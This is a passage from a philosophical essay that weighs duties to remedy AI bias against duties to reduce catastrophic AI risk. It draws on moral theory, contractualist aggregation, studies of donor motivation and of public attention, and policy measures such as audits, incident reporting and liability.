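Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) argues that absolute prohibitions are hard to apply under uncertainty. In its example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. An absolutist may think it is permissible to shoot him if he is trying to kill them, but never if he is innocent. If she refuses to shoot whenever he might be innocent, she will hardly ever be able to defend anyone. Suppose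 instead that she shoots when she is at least 95% sure of guilt, and two skiers on separate slopes are each 96% likely to be guilty. She may shoot either one, but the chance that both are guilty is only about 92%, so it seems she may not shoot both. Michael Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) extends the problem to every theory that ranks one kind of reason absolutely above another.

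A defender of premise 4 faces the same difficulty if the catastrophe might be an injustice. If she counts every chance of injustice, however small, then B also prevents injustice, and she has to compare the expected amounts. B prevents more when the chance that the catastrophe would wrong its victims exceeds 1 in 32, the same threshold as for someone who gives justice a very large weight.

She could count only injustices that a programme is certain to prevent. This favours A, but only because A is certain to work in the example, and real audits sometimes fail. Under this rule, a programme sure to prevent one accusation would rank above one with a 99% chance of preventing 5,000, and few critics of biased AI would want that.

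Or she could ignore chances below some level, such as 1%. That rules out B, but it also rules out checking a claimant's file when the check has a 0.5% chance of preventing a false accusation. A thousand such checks would have a 99% chance of preventing at least one false accusation, yet under this rule the office would have no justice-based reason to do any of them.

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach defend absolutism by arguing that absolutists can use orthodox expected utility theory to deal with risk. This may save absolutism from incoherence, but it doesn't help the critic much, because an absolutist who compares expected amounts of injustice will choose B unless she is nearly certain that the catastrophe would wrong nobody.

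She should also ask whether B's side includes an injustice that is already happening. If a developer already wrongs everyone by endangering them without justification, that wrong is as certain as the accusations. B would remove only a tiny part of the risk, so it wouldn't end that wrong. A programme that stopped the reckless work altogether would end it for 8 billion people.

### A threshold for catastrophe

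Many people who think justice normally comes first make an exception for disasters, or what Nozick called "catastrophic moral horror". Under a threshold rule, the claimants' rights decide the matter until the consequences of respecting them are bad enough, and then the consequences decide it. The deaths of 8 billion people must be past any reasonable threshold, but it is much less clear that a one in a million chance of preventing them is enough to override those rights.

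If only the size of the possible disaster matters, any chance of averting it is enough. The government would have to abandon the claimants for a programme with a one in a trillion chance of averting the catastrophe, even though the programme would prevent only 0.008 expected deaths. If the threshold applies to expected deaths, B, which would prevent 8,000, would pass a threshold of 1,000 but not one of 10,000. Officials could change the result by splitting B into ten projects or merging it with others. If the rule requires a high chance of success, B fails, and so would each of 100,000 programmes like it, even if together they would remove a 10% risk that everyone dies.

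A better rule would consider the whole danger and everything people could do about it. A wartime government decides whether to ration sugar based on the danger to the country, not on whether one family's sugar would win the war. For AI, the relevant figure is how much of the total risk good policy could remove. Even on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% by 2100, that could be far more than one in a million, and it plausibly crosses the threshold. But the government would also have to add up what all its safety programmes together take from people like the claimants, and show that it couldn't find the money elsewhere.

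### The argument from high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill defend a modest relative of the threshold rule. They want to show that people ought to choose what is best for the far future, even if morality is not only about producing good outcomes. Their stakes-sensitivity argument runs:

1. When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraints apply and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
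2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

A personal prerogative is a permission to give special weight to one's own life and projects. One argument for the first premise is that in a war people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. Another is that Kant is commonly criticized for not allowing a lie even to save a friend's life.

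In the worked example, whether the argument applies matters more than how strong it is. Greaves and MacAskill exclude decisions in which a serious side-constraint applies, and they say something close to absolutism is more plausible for such constraints. A government whose office is falsely accusing people is violating a constraint, so their argument doesn't justify carrying on to fund B. Hayden Wilkinson notes in *How to neglect the long term* that the argument might cover only decisions about allocating donations and other altruistic efforts. It applies most naturally to a donor choosing between a charity that helps claimants appeal and a laboratory that studies AI safety. Barrett and Schmidt consider a broader version for institutions, in which very high stakes also outweigh justice, but they recognise many people will find it hard to accept.

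In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, Charlotte Unruh rejects even the modest version. She thinks deontologists, who believe that some acts are right or wrong regardless of their overall results, can say that beneficence is "limited in principle". On her view, it is an imperfect duty with built-in latitude, not a general duty to make things go best that personal prerogatives then restrict. A donor who chooses A therefore does nothing wrong, even if B would do 32 times as much good.

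Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, answers her in a forum post, *In defense of stakes sensitivity*. He imagines a woman whose finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. She lifts her finger without pressing, explaining that she is committed to the cause of music and a rescue wouldn't advance it. Chappell thinks it is indecent to claim the freedom not to help when helping requires no sacrifice. If a second button would support the arts and only one of the two can work, some people may think she can choose the arts over a single life, but hardly anyone would think so if the first button prevented a genocide.

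He adds that good people don't only ask what duty requires. Even if neither donation is a duty, doing more good is better than doing less, and someone deciding carefully will want to know which donation does more. Unruh anticipates this reply and says that if helping present people and helping future people both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the larger stakes make.

Chappell's position in this exchange about the buttons is stronger, because it is hard to defend a limit on beneficence that permits failing to save a life when saving it would burden no one. But choosing B over A does burden others, since 5,000 people face accusations as a result. Unruh's view is also less useful to critics of AI safety spending than it looks, because if donors have latitude, a donor who chooses B does nothing wrong either. The critics still need a separate argument that A is a matter of justice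 for the person choosing.

A commenter on Chappell's post raises a different objection, credited to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, that many small benefits may add up to a much better outcome without adding up to a much stronger reason to act. Karri Heikkinen likewise argues that the principle about stakes creates the conflict between longtermism and theories that limit how far benefits can be added up. If they are right, the 8,000 expected deaths are the wrong measure of how strong our reason to act is.

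### Comparing people one at a time

All the rules so far add together the losses of different people. In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), Curran gives an example that makes this look like a mistake. A bystander sees a driverless train heading towards a man lying unconscious on the track. She can stop it, but that will make the passengers late. It seems she must stop it however many passengers there are. If delays added up, enough of them would outweigh the man's death. Yet no passenger suffers the total delay, and it seems disrespectful to the man to weigh that total against his life.

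Contractualists instead compare complaints one at a time. Suppose the government could name the 5,000 people whom A would protect. Each has a complaint worth 0.05 of a death. Each of the 8 billion people whom B would protect has a complaint worth 0.000001 of a death, which is 50,000 times weaker.

In reality nobody knows beforehand who the 5,000 will be. If a million claimants are equally at risk of a false accusation, each has a 1 in 200 chance of facing one, so each has a complaint worth 0.00025 of a death. That is still 250 times stronger than anyone's complaint in favour of B. The complaints would be equal only if the risk of accusation were spread over 250 million people, or if B lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 4,000. A reduction that large would remove a sixteenth of the total risk from AI by 2100, on the superforecasters' median estimate. Counting future generations adds trillions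 of people to B's side, but none of them individually has a stronger complaint.

Curran reaches a similar result in the case of Arthur, a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research for a country of 100 million people. The research would cut each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million, saving 50 lives in expectation. But as in her example of Donald and the volcano, the dying have by far the strongest ex ante complaints, so Arthur must save the ten.

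Some theories let smaller complaints add up against a larger one, within limits. They let a government save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death because quadriplegia, unlike a headache, is bad enough to be relevant to a death. Under a test Curran derives from the work of the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, a smaller complaint is relevant only if the person who has it could permissibly refuse to bear that loss to save a stranger from the larger one. Her example is Harry, who sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a tiny risk that a vehicle will kill him, but it would be wrong not to cross. So a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a near-certain death, and 100 million tiny risks can't add up against the ten patients.

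The test gives a less clear answer about A and B. According to Greaves and MacAskill, cycling 35 miles carries a one in a million risk of death. It would probably be wrong to refuse such a risk if taking it were the only way to save a stranger from an accusation that could make her lose her home. It might not be wrong to refuse if the accusation would be withdrawn within a week.

The result might change if we judged complaints ex post. In an earlier paper, *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022), Curran imagines a hospital with five doses of a medicine. Bernard is dying and needs all five. The doses could instead protect five healthy people, one dose each. Without them, exactly one of the five will catch the disease and die. Ex ante, Bernard's complaint is five times as strong as anyone else's. Ex post, someone in the group will certainly die without the medicine, and that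 person's complaint is as strong as Bernard's.

This way of judging strengthens the case for A. Without A, 5,000 people will certainly face false accusations, so there are 5,000 undiscounted complaints even though nobody knows whose they are. It would also favor the AI research in Arthur's case if each person's risk were independent, because about 50 more people would then die without the research. But the catastrophe, like the volcano, would kill either everyone or nobody. Curran therefore counts 100 million complaints of death and discounts each by 99.99995%, the chance that the research makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. For B the discount is 99.9999%, which leaves each complaint 50,000 times weaker than that of each person A protects.

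She also asks what Arthur could say to the ten patients. He can't tell them that others would have died if he had saved them, because he is almost certain that nobody would have. The government would be in the same position with the people it left open to false accusations.

### Problems with comparing people one at a time

Curran discusses an objection from Kacper Kowalczyk about the order of the steps. She discounts complaints for improbability before asking whether they are relevant. If she asked about relevance first, each of the 8 billion people would have a complaint of death, which is certainly relevant when weighed against a false accusation. Adding up these complaints and then discounting them again gives 8,000 deaths, which favors B.

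She replies with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but expose the one inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk from a falling plane. If we decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them for improbability, the passengers' convenience is irrelevant compared with his death, and the route can never be permitted. The example is a good reason to let improbability weaken a complaint, but because only one person on the island is at risk, it doesn't show that 8 billion weakened complaints must be outweighed by 5,000 others.

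Another objection is that her case against long-term projects doesn't apply to big risks. She answers that people can't reliably control the very far future, so they can reduce even a large risk only slightly, which makes the complaints weak. This is plausible for events thousands of years away, but much less so for a catastrophe that a few companies might cause within decades, because a government could inspect those companies or stop their work. B's one in a million is stipulated for one programme, and a policy that removed a sixteenth of the risk would generate complaints as strong as those of the million claimants.

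The view also counts against precautions that nearly everyone accepts, such as protecting Curran's city from its volcano. Greaves and MacAskill mention a British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War and a citizen deciding whether to vote. In at least some such cases people ought to act, even though the benefit to any other individual is minute. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a note that none of their examples involves passing up the chance to save many identified people. This concession matters more for repair than for programme A, because the falsely accused families can be identified and the people programme A protects cannot yet be.

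Curran suggests defending precautions against natural disasters by asking why their chance of saving anyone is low. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives in an earthquake, and one will probably happen over a long enough period. For long-term projects, the chance is low because they may not work at all. Measures against AI catastrophe include both kinds. Stockpiles of protective masks would probably help after an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, but nobody knows whether today's research would stop a superintelligent system.

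Her other defence justifies a whole programme of precautions at once, but she points out a flaw in it. If the programme can be expected to save lives, adding a useless project doesn't change that, so the defence justifies the useless project too.

The most awkward case for someone who wants bias to come first is a choice between programme A and treating a single dying patient. She stands to lose her life, and no claimant's complaint is worth more than a twentieth of hers. If different people's losses can't be added together, the government must treat her and leave all 5,000 people to be falsely accused. If some losses can be added, A might take priority, but only if a false accusation is serious enough to be relevant to a death. Many instances of AI bias, such as a slightly lower ranking on a hiring site, clearly aren't. Under a rule that stops 8 billion tiny risks from outweighing the claimants,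 the government would therefore often have to neglect bias in favour of a few people in greater need.

This rule also has nothing to do with justice. It favors A because the harm is concentrated on fewer people, and it would still favor A if the 5,000 were about to suffer an equally bad illness that was nobody's fault. The rule could support the critic's conclusion in some cases, but that support would not depend on premise 4.

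Curran doesn't claim to have refuted longtermism. She still thinks a plausible theory should require saving the man on the track and at least permit reducing catastrophic risks, but she suggests that perhaps no theory can consistently do both.

### Acting on tiny probabilities

Even someone who is willing to add up losses may hesitate over B. It has a 999,999 in a million chance of changing nothing, while 5,000 people certainly face accusations that the government could have prevented. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean being willing to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for sure and a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a billion billion). The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives in expectation, but it almost certainly leaves 1,000 people to die without saving anyone else.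 They consider this one of the most plausible ways their case for longtermism could fail.

Their main reply comes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who show that avoiding fanaticism creates other problems. Almost everyone would give up a certainty of saving 1,000 people for a 99.9% chance of saving a million. Repeating this kind of swap, each time for a slightly less likely but far larger benefit, eventually leads to a minute chance of an astronomical benefit. Anyone with consistent preferences who rejects that final gamble must refuse one of the swaps, however much larger the benefit it offers. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity and show that it leads to implausibly extreme caution in other cases.

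This is a problem for theories that reject a tiny chance of a benefit, however large the benefit. It doesn't show that the government must choose B, because B's benefit is limited to the 8 billion people alive now. Someone could reject B at those odds while admitting that a much larger benefit would be worth the risk. The argument is stronger against people who count future generations, because the number of possible lives has no obvious limit.

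Greaves and MacAskill also reply that people reasonably act on one-in-a-million chances all the time, for example when they wear a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride. This shows that such a chance is not too small to matter. But a helmet is cheap and protects the person who wears it, whereas the people who would be worse off under B are mostly not the people who chose it.

The worry also depends on who is acting. If $1 billion would reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000, as estimated, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers it by about one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that hardly any everyday decision depends on a chance that small. Barrett and Schmidt argue that the problem is much less serious for institutions, which have a far better chance of making a difference. A government, for example, can require every developer on its territory to submit to inspections. A donor who prefers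 to help 20 falsely accused families this year therefore has a much better excuse for ignoring the catastrophe than the government does.

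## Who owes which duty, and when do the duties conflict?

A donor and a government can have different duties even when they face the same choice between two programmes, because an agent's duties depend on what it has done and what it controls. The table shows what each of five agents owes. A frontier developer builds the most capable models, and a third party neither runs the biased system nor creates the risk.

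| Agent | Duty about AI bias | Duty about AI catastrophe | Can one replace the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a biased system | Justice: stop and repair | Usually beneficence | No |
| Frontier developer with no part in a biased system | A general duty to promote justice | Justice: don't impose an unjustified risk | No |
| Company that is both | Justice | Justice | No |
| Government | Justice: repair its own wrongs and protect residents from other people's | Justice until the risk to residents is tolerable, then beneficence | No, but it may have to choose an order |
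| Third party | A general duty to promote justice | The same for people alive now, beneficence for people who may never exist | Usually yes |

### Companies

The benefits office owes it to the claimants to stop the false accusations and repair the harm. It doesn't contribute to the danger of an AI takeover, so anything it did about that danger would be beneficence. Premise 3 is true of the office, which must pay the claimants before it gives anything to safety research, just as Ross's debtor must pay his debts before giving to charity. The exception is a deployer that adds to the danger itself, for example by giving an AI agent irrevocable control of a power station.

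Deployers often know too little about their systems. Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with companies' filings to American investors. They found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 58% of the incidents in which they supplied the system, but before only 24% of those in which they had only deployed it. The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about faulty products, and point out that a supplier can change its model without telling its customers. Suppliers therefore owe deployers information, and a deployer that can't get it has a strong reason not to use the system on people.

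For a frontier developer, the duties are reversed. It must not impose a risk on everyone that it can't justify, while its duty to address other companies' biased hiring tools is the same as its duty to address any other injustice. But employers and public offices build products on general-purpose models, so a frontier developer can come to share a customer's duty to stop the bias.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) classified the world's 100 largest listed companies by their roles in AI. Ninety-six deployed AI and 13 built general-purpose models, so at least nine were both developers and deployers.

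Such a company can't excuse a biased product by funding safety research, even if the research also lowers the victims' risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. It can't substitute that benefit for what it owes them without their agreement, and the benefit is too small anyway. Suppose its hiring tool cost a woman a job paying $50,000 a year. At the US government's value of $10 million per life, the research would have to cut her chance of dying by 1 in 200 to make up for a single year's pay. That is more than the superforecasters' median estimate of the whole risk of extinction from AI by 2100.

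The company also can't excuse a reckless launch by auditing the model for bias. The audit may ensure that the model treats ethnic groups alike, but it doesn't lower anyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe.

A company that lacks the staff to fix a biased product and make another one safe at the same time can still meet its duties not to discriminate and not to endanger people, by holding both products back. Suppose it needs 60 engineers to fix a hiring tool and 60 to make a new model safe enough to launch, but has only 100. It can withdraw the tool and postpone the launch, which takes hardly any engineers, and then work on one after the other. The duties seem to conflict only if both products have to be on the market, and avoiding lost sales is a weak justification for wronging anyone.

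The duties conflict when stopping would itself do harm or isn't possible. Hospitals may depend on a diagnostic system that works badly for some patients, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. A company may then have to decide which problem its engineers work on first, but it is to blame for being in that position.

### Governments

A government can wrong people directly, as when its benefits office falsely accuses them, or it can fail to protect them from others, such as a reckless developer. Wronging people directly usually seems worse. Crisp and Pummer (2020) suggest in *Effective Justice* that someone may have a stringent duty not to steal purses without an equally stringent duty to stop others from stealing them.

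On that view, the government with too few inspectors should deal with its own office first. But it doesn't need inspectors to stop the false accusations. A minister can order the office to switch off the model and restore everyone's payments until officials have checked each file. This would cost money and let some fraudsters keep their benefits for a while, but it would free most of the inspectors to supervise the developer. The two tasks would then compete for inspectors only during the slower work of calculating losses and compensating people.

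The choice is harder if the biased system belongs to a private employer. The government would then be protecting people from someone else's wrong whether it fixed the bias or reduced the risk of catastrophe, so the example of the purses gives it no reason to put either first.

Governments also have less freedom than donors to ignore good that they could do. Barrett and Schmidt give several reasons why a duty of beneficence applies more clearly to institutions than to individuals. One person's efforts may make no difference to a problem that needs millions of people to act, but a state can make them all act. People can object that constant giving would leave no room for their own lives, but this objection hardly applies to a ministry. A mother may put her own children first, but Goodin argues that a legislator shouldn't favour hers when writing a law. Barrett and Schmidt accept that some of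 these problems may return for the individuals who have to reform institutions, and that governments might be justified in favouring their own citizens.

If they are right, a minister who neglects a serious risk to people not yet born can't reply, as a donor might, that she prefers other causes. She has to show that she needed the money for something more important.

### Third parties and other people's injustice

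A donor with €50,000 or a programmer choosing a research topic has usually wronged neither the people harmed by biased AI nor the people a developer endangers. If only wrongdoers have duties of justice here, the argument for putting bias first doesn't apply to the donor or the programmer, though they are often the people critics want to persuade. Buolamwini, for example, objects that playing down present harms in favour of hypothetical ones diverts valuable resources as well as legislators' attention.

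Rawls's natural duty of justice could include them. In *A Theory of Justice* he argues that everyone has a duty to support the just institutions that apply to them and, at least when it wouldn't burden them too much, to help establish just arrangements that don't exist yet. People owe this duty to one another whatever jobs they hold or promises they have made. So a programmer who could help a legal charity expose the fraud model has a reason of justice to do so, even though she didn't build it.

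In practice, Rawls's duty is close to a duty of beneficence. The limit on how much it can demand leaves the programmer some choice about how much to do. Because she has the duty to everyone, no particular claimant can insist that she work on his case instead of another injustice. The duty also covers more than bias. A country with no rules about how much danger a developer may impose on the public lacks a just arrangement, so campaigning for such rules also fulfills the duty.

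Crisp and Pummer make a stronger claim about third parties. Effective altruism encourages people to do as much good as they can with the time and money they give to others, and Crisp and Pummer argue that a similar view makes sense for justice. On this view, people have a reason to promote justice for everyone, regardless of race, gender or personal relationship, and a stronger reason to promote more justice than less. Preventing a given amount of injustice matters equally however just the world already is, whereas the reason to preserve another species might fade once there are ten thousand species.

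Some philosophers would object that justice requires us to respect people, not to produce as much respect as possible. Crisp and Pummer reply with the case of Donald, who is about to commit some small injustices and some larger and more numerous ones. If you can prevent only one set, you seem to have more reason to prevent the second, other things being equal. They accept that a theory of justice could consistently deny this, much as some Stoics thought all wrongs were equally wrong.

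Crisp and Pummer give the example of a donor who wants to spend $60,000 on justice in education. The money could pay a relatively poor American student's fees at an elite university, or help Oxfam build several schools for hundreds of girls in the developing world. They think that, as far as justice is concerned, the donor has more reason to choose the schools.

So numbers matter again. Suppose €50,000 would pay for either lawyers to win 25 claimants' appeals or a lawsuit with a one in five chance of forcing every benefits office in the country to test its models. The tests would prevent 1,000 false accusations, so the lawsuit would prevent 200 on average. A donor who wants to reduce injustice as much as possible therefore has a good reason to choose the lawsuit.

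But she also has to compare the lawsuit with every other injustice in the world, including any that reckless developers commit, and her money may do more elsewhere than it would against biased software in a rich country. Crisp and Pummer expect the charities that prevent the most injustice to be largely the same as those that do the most good, since both fight extreme poverty. They add that the overlap may be smaller for people who prioritize existential risk, depending partly on whether future people can be victims of injustice.

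It may also be impossible to add up justice in this way. Strict audit rules might protect job applicants from discrimination but also help the largest companies dominate the market, because small rivals can't afford the audits. Crisp and Pummer accept that if fair treatment and fair institutions are fundamentally different things, there may be no answer to which option promotes more justice overall. They suggest people could still ask what they have most reason to do.

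Crisp and Pummer also note that promoting justice may involve righting past wrongs as well as preventing new ones. A donor can partly right a past wrong by paying the rent that a falsely accused family missed, but the office remains responsible for the rest.

Sometimes a third party has much less choice. Suppose the programmer discovers, while studying the fraud model for her thesis, that it singles out one ethnic minority, and nobody outside the office knows. Although she could have chosen another topic, she can't keep quiet now, because she is in much the same position as the man beside the pond. An independent researcher who finds that a new model can explain how to make a nerve agent also has to tell someone, although she should begin with the developer or a regulator rather than the newspapers.

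### Victims of injustice and victims of misfortune

Two families have lost their homes, one because the benefits office falsely accused the parents of fraud and the other because of a flood. A donor can afford to rehouse only one of them. If she ought to choose the falsely accused family, then injustice gives third parties a reason to help beyond the harm it causes.

Crisp and Pummer find it plausible that people have a reason of justice to prevent other people's wrongdoing, but acknowledge that this is controversial. Jeff McMahan, Scanlon and Johann Frick have argued that there is no such additional reason, and that the only reason to prevent a wrong is to prevent its bad effects. It is hard to think what the donor could say to the flooded family, who are just as homeless and can't help the fact that nobody wronged them.

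Most of the reasons to help the falsely accused family first don't depend on giving injustice extra weight. The parents may have lost their reputation as well as their home, so they may be worse off than they look. On Hellman's account, the office may also have demeaned them. Publicising their case could stop the office from falsely accusing other people, while rehousing the flooded family won't prevent another flood. But the falsely accused family has a claim against the office, which may eventually pay, and the flooded family may have nobody else to turn to.

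If the families are equal in all these respects, the donor seems free to help either. Citizens of the country concerned have a stronger reason to favour victims of injustice, because the office acts in their name and spends their taxes, so they aren't entirely third parties. A foreign foundation that pays for AI safety research instead of claimants' lawyers may be choosing the less valuable project, but it isn't wronging the claimants.

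### Which argument persuades donors?

Even if justice doesn't bind third parties more strictly, an appeal to justice might persuade more of them to act. Buckland, Lindauer, Rodríguez-Arias and their co-authors tested this for global poverty in *Testing the Motivational Strength of Positive and Negative Duty Arguments* (2021). They compared an argument from Peter Singer with one from Thomas Pogge. Singer argues that people have a positive duty to prevent suffering when they can do so with little sacrifice. Pogge argues that citizens of rich countries violate a negative duty not to harm, because they help to impose unjust economic rules on the poor.

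The researchers first randomly assigned 441 students in Spain and the United States to read a version of one of these arguments or an unrelated argument for exercising outdoors. The students then rated, from 0 to 6, how much they agreed that people have a moral duty to donate to effective aid agencies.

In a separate experiment, 90 American users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read one of the arguments or none. Each had a 1 in 30 chance of receiving $20 and decided how much of it to pass on to a charity for the global poor. The researchers then repeated this experiment with 265 participants, giving the comparison group the argument about exercise. The average results were:

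| Argument | Agreement with a duty to donate (0 to 6) | Donation out of $20 | Donation in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping (Singer) | 3.72 | $9.12 | $7.52 |
| Not harming (Pogge) | 3.63 | $8.63 | $8.30 |
| Comparison group | 3.22 | $4.70 | $6.31 |

The difference between Singer's argument and Pogge's was never statistically significant. Among the students, only Singer's argument did significantly better than the comparison. In the first donation experiment both arguments did significantly better, but in the repeat only Pogge's did. These results don't fit either of two common predictions, that people would reject Pogge's accusation of harm more readily than Singer's argument, or that the accusation would move them to give more.

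The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference, and people can easily be generous with $20 they will probably never receive. Pogge also argues that readers share responsibility for the injustice, which isn't true of a pure third party. So the experiments give critics little reason to expect that calling AI bias an injustice will raise more money than describing the suffering it causes. They can't settle which duty is stricter, because people may be moved by a bad argument or unmoved by a good one.

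### Does one concern crowd out the other?

In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk, discusses the editorial as an example of critics wanting to set aside the subject of existential risk. These critics worry that attention to a possible catastrophe distracts from present harms.

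Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated AI's risks and benefits on measures such as likelihood and impact.

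The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the May experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger June experiment. Participants in June also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

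This is good evidence against a simple version of the worry, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias. But participants read the headlines only once and weren't deciding how to spend a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

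The events of 2023 offer a rough test of what institutions do when warnings of extinction receive wide coverage, as they first did that spring. Google searches for algorithmic bias rose, and searches for critics such as Buolamwini and Gebru stayed level or rose. The Ford and MacArthur foundations gave major grants to groups that work on present harms, including the Algorithmic Justice League. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. President Biden's October executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

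At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing international processes and national governments could deal with the other harms better. These trends, like those behind Swoboda and colleagues' similar conclusion, can't show what would have happened without the warnings. They are also three years old. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both bias and dangerous models.

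More recently, Saeri and colleagues searched public documents, mostly from early 2026, of 200 large companies for any acknowledgement of 24 risks from AI. Among the 100 largest, 41% acknowledged discrimination, more than any other risk. Only 4% acknowledged dangerous capabilities and 2% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals. Of the 13 companies that build general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts in the team's Delphi study had rated most severe.

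These figures leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't publicly traded and whose leaders have warned openly about catastrophe. A company can also acknowledge a risk without acting on it. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of company annual reports, found that the share mentioning AI risk was roughly fifteen times higher in 2025 than in 2020, but almost none disclosed actual harm.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because companies disclose harms that could cost them money. People who suffer discrimination can complain, seek compensation or take their business elsewhere, whereas disinformation harms the public as a whole and rarely gives any individual a claim. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, compared with 2% of incidents that damaged society as a whole, such as disinformation.

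Among incidents in which discrimination or toxic content harmed groups of people, companies had failed to disclose the relevant risk in 85% of those before 2024 but only 3% of those since.

Allmendinger and colleagues didn't study extinction, but extinction risk also falls on everyone at once, so companies probably have the same weak incentive to disclose it. Their findings therefore suggest that companies may give more attention to a duty owed to identifiable people who can enforce it, even when more is at stake elsewhere. Companies' disclosures don't support the worry that talk of catastrophe has crowded out bias, but they don't show how companies divide their budgets or staff.

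### Measures that serve both aims

Independent audits can help with both bias and catastrophic risk. In either case, auditors need access to the system, records of its behaviour, and protection from a company that dislikes their findings. But an audit for bias needs data on decisions about each group, which the deployer usually holds, while a test for dangerous abilities needs the developer's model with its safeguards switched off.

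Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. In another of their examples, injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. Illinois could apply the same rules on access and independence to lending and policing systems, which the Chicago Crusader complained are left out of the state's audit law.

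Incident reporting could also serve both. Under the EU's AI Act, serious incidents include deaths and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination laws. But the rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and Saeri and colleagues found few other channels for confidential reports as of August 2026. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but the public can't see the reports.

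Confidentiality can hinder efforts to fix biased AI but help reduce the risk of catastrophe. A rejected job applicant may never learn that she has a claim unless reports about the hiring tool are public, but publishing exactly how a model helped someone make a pathogen would be reckless. A regulator could publish which system was involved and whom it harmed, while keeping the dangerous details secret.

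Legal liability compensates victims of bias and gives companies a reason to test their systems before release. The punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses would extend this incentive to catastrophic risks. Where nobody has a legal claim, a fine can replace a lawsuit. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that fining companies for harms to the public would make those harms a financial risk, which companies would then be likely to manage.

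Campaigners may also have reason to cooperate. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about harms closer to their own lives, such as job loss. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, people who worry mainly about catastrophe may win more support for regulation by also campaigning against AI's current harms.

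### Where the conflict is real

Shared measures still need money and people. Suppose a government has 30 inspectors, and any agency needs ten of its staff to run its legal department, secure offices and reporting system. Two agencies of 15 inspectors, one for bias and one for catastrophe, would each have only five left to investigate cases. A single agency would have 20 left, or ten for each problem, but any inspector it sent to the developer would still be unavailable to help the claimants.

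Staff are harder to move than money. An expert who can tell whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent probably can't tell whether an official was right to stop a disabled woman's payments, so moving that expert to benefits cases would help claimants little. The two programmes compete more for machine learning engineers, who can test for both kinds of problem and can usually earn more at a company than at a regulator. The programmes also compete for time in parliament, because a government may pass one major law on AI and then turn to other issues.

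A precaution against AI bias or AI catastrophe can occasionally make the other danger worse. Withholding a powerful model from the public makes it harder to misuse, but may also stop outside researchers from checking it for bias. If a developer postpones a new model for more safety tests, its customers may keep using an older one that makes more mistakes about minorities. Regulators can reduce the first problem by giving independent researchers supervised access, and the second by requiring deployers to fix or withdraw the older model during the delay, but both remedies take up the same inspectors' time.
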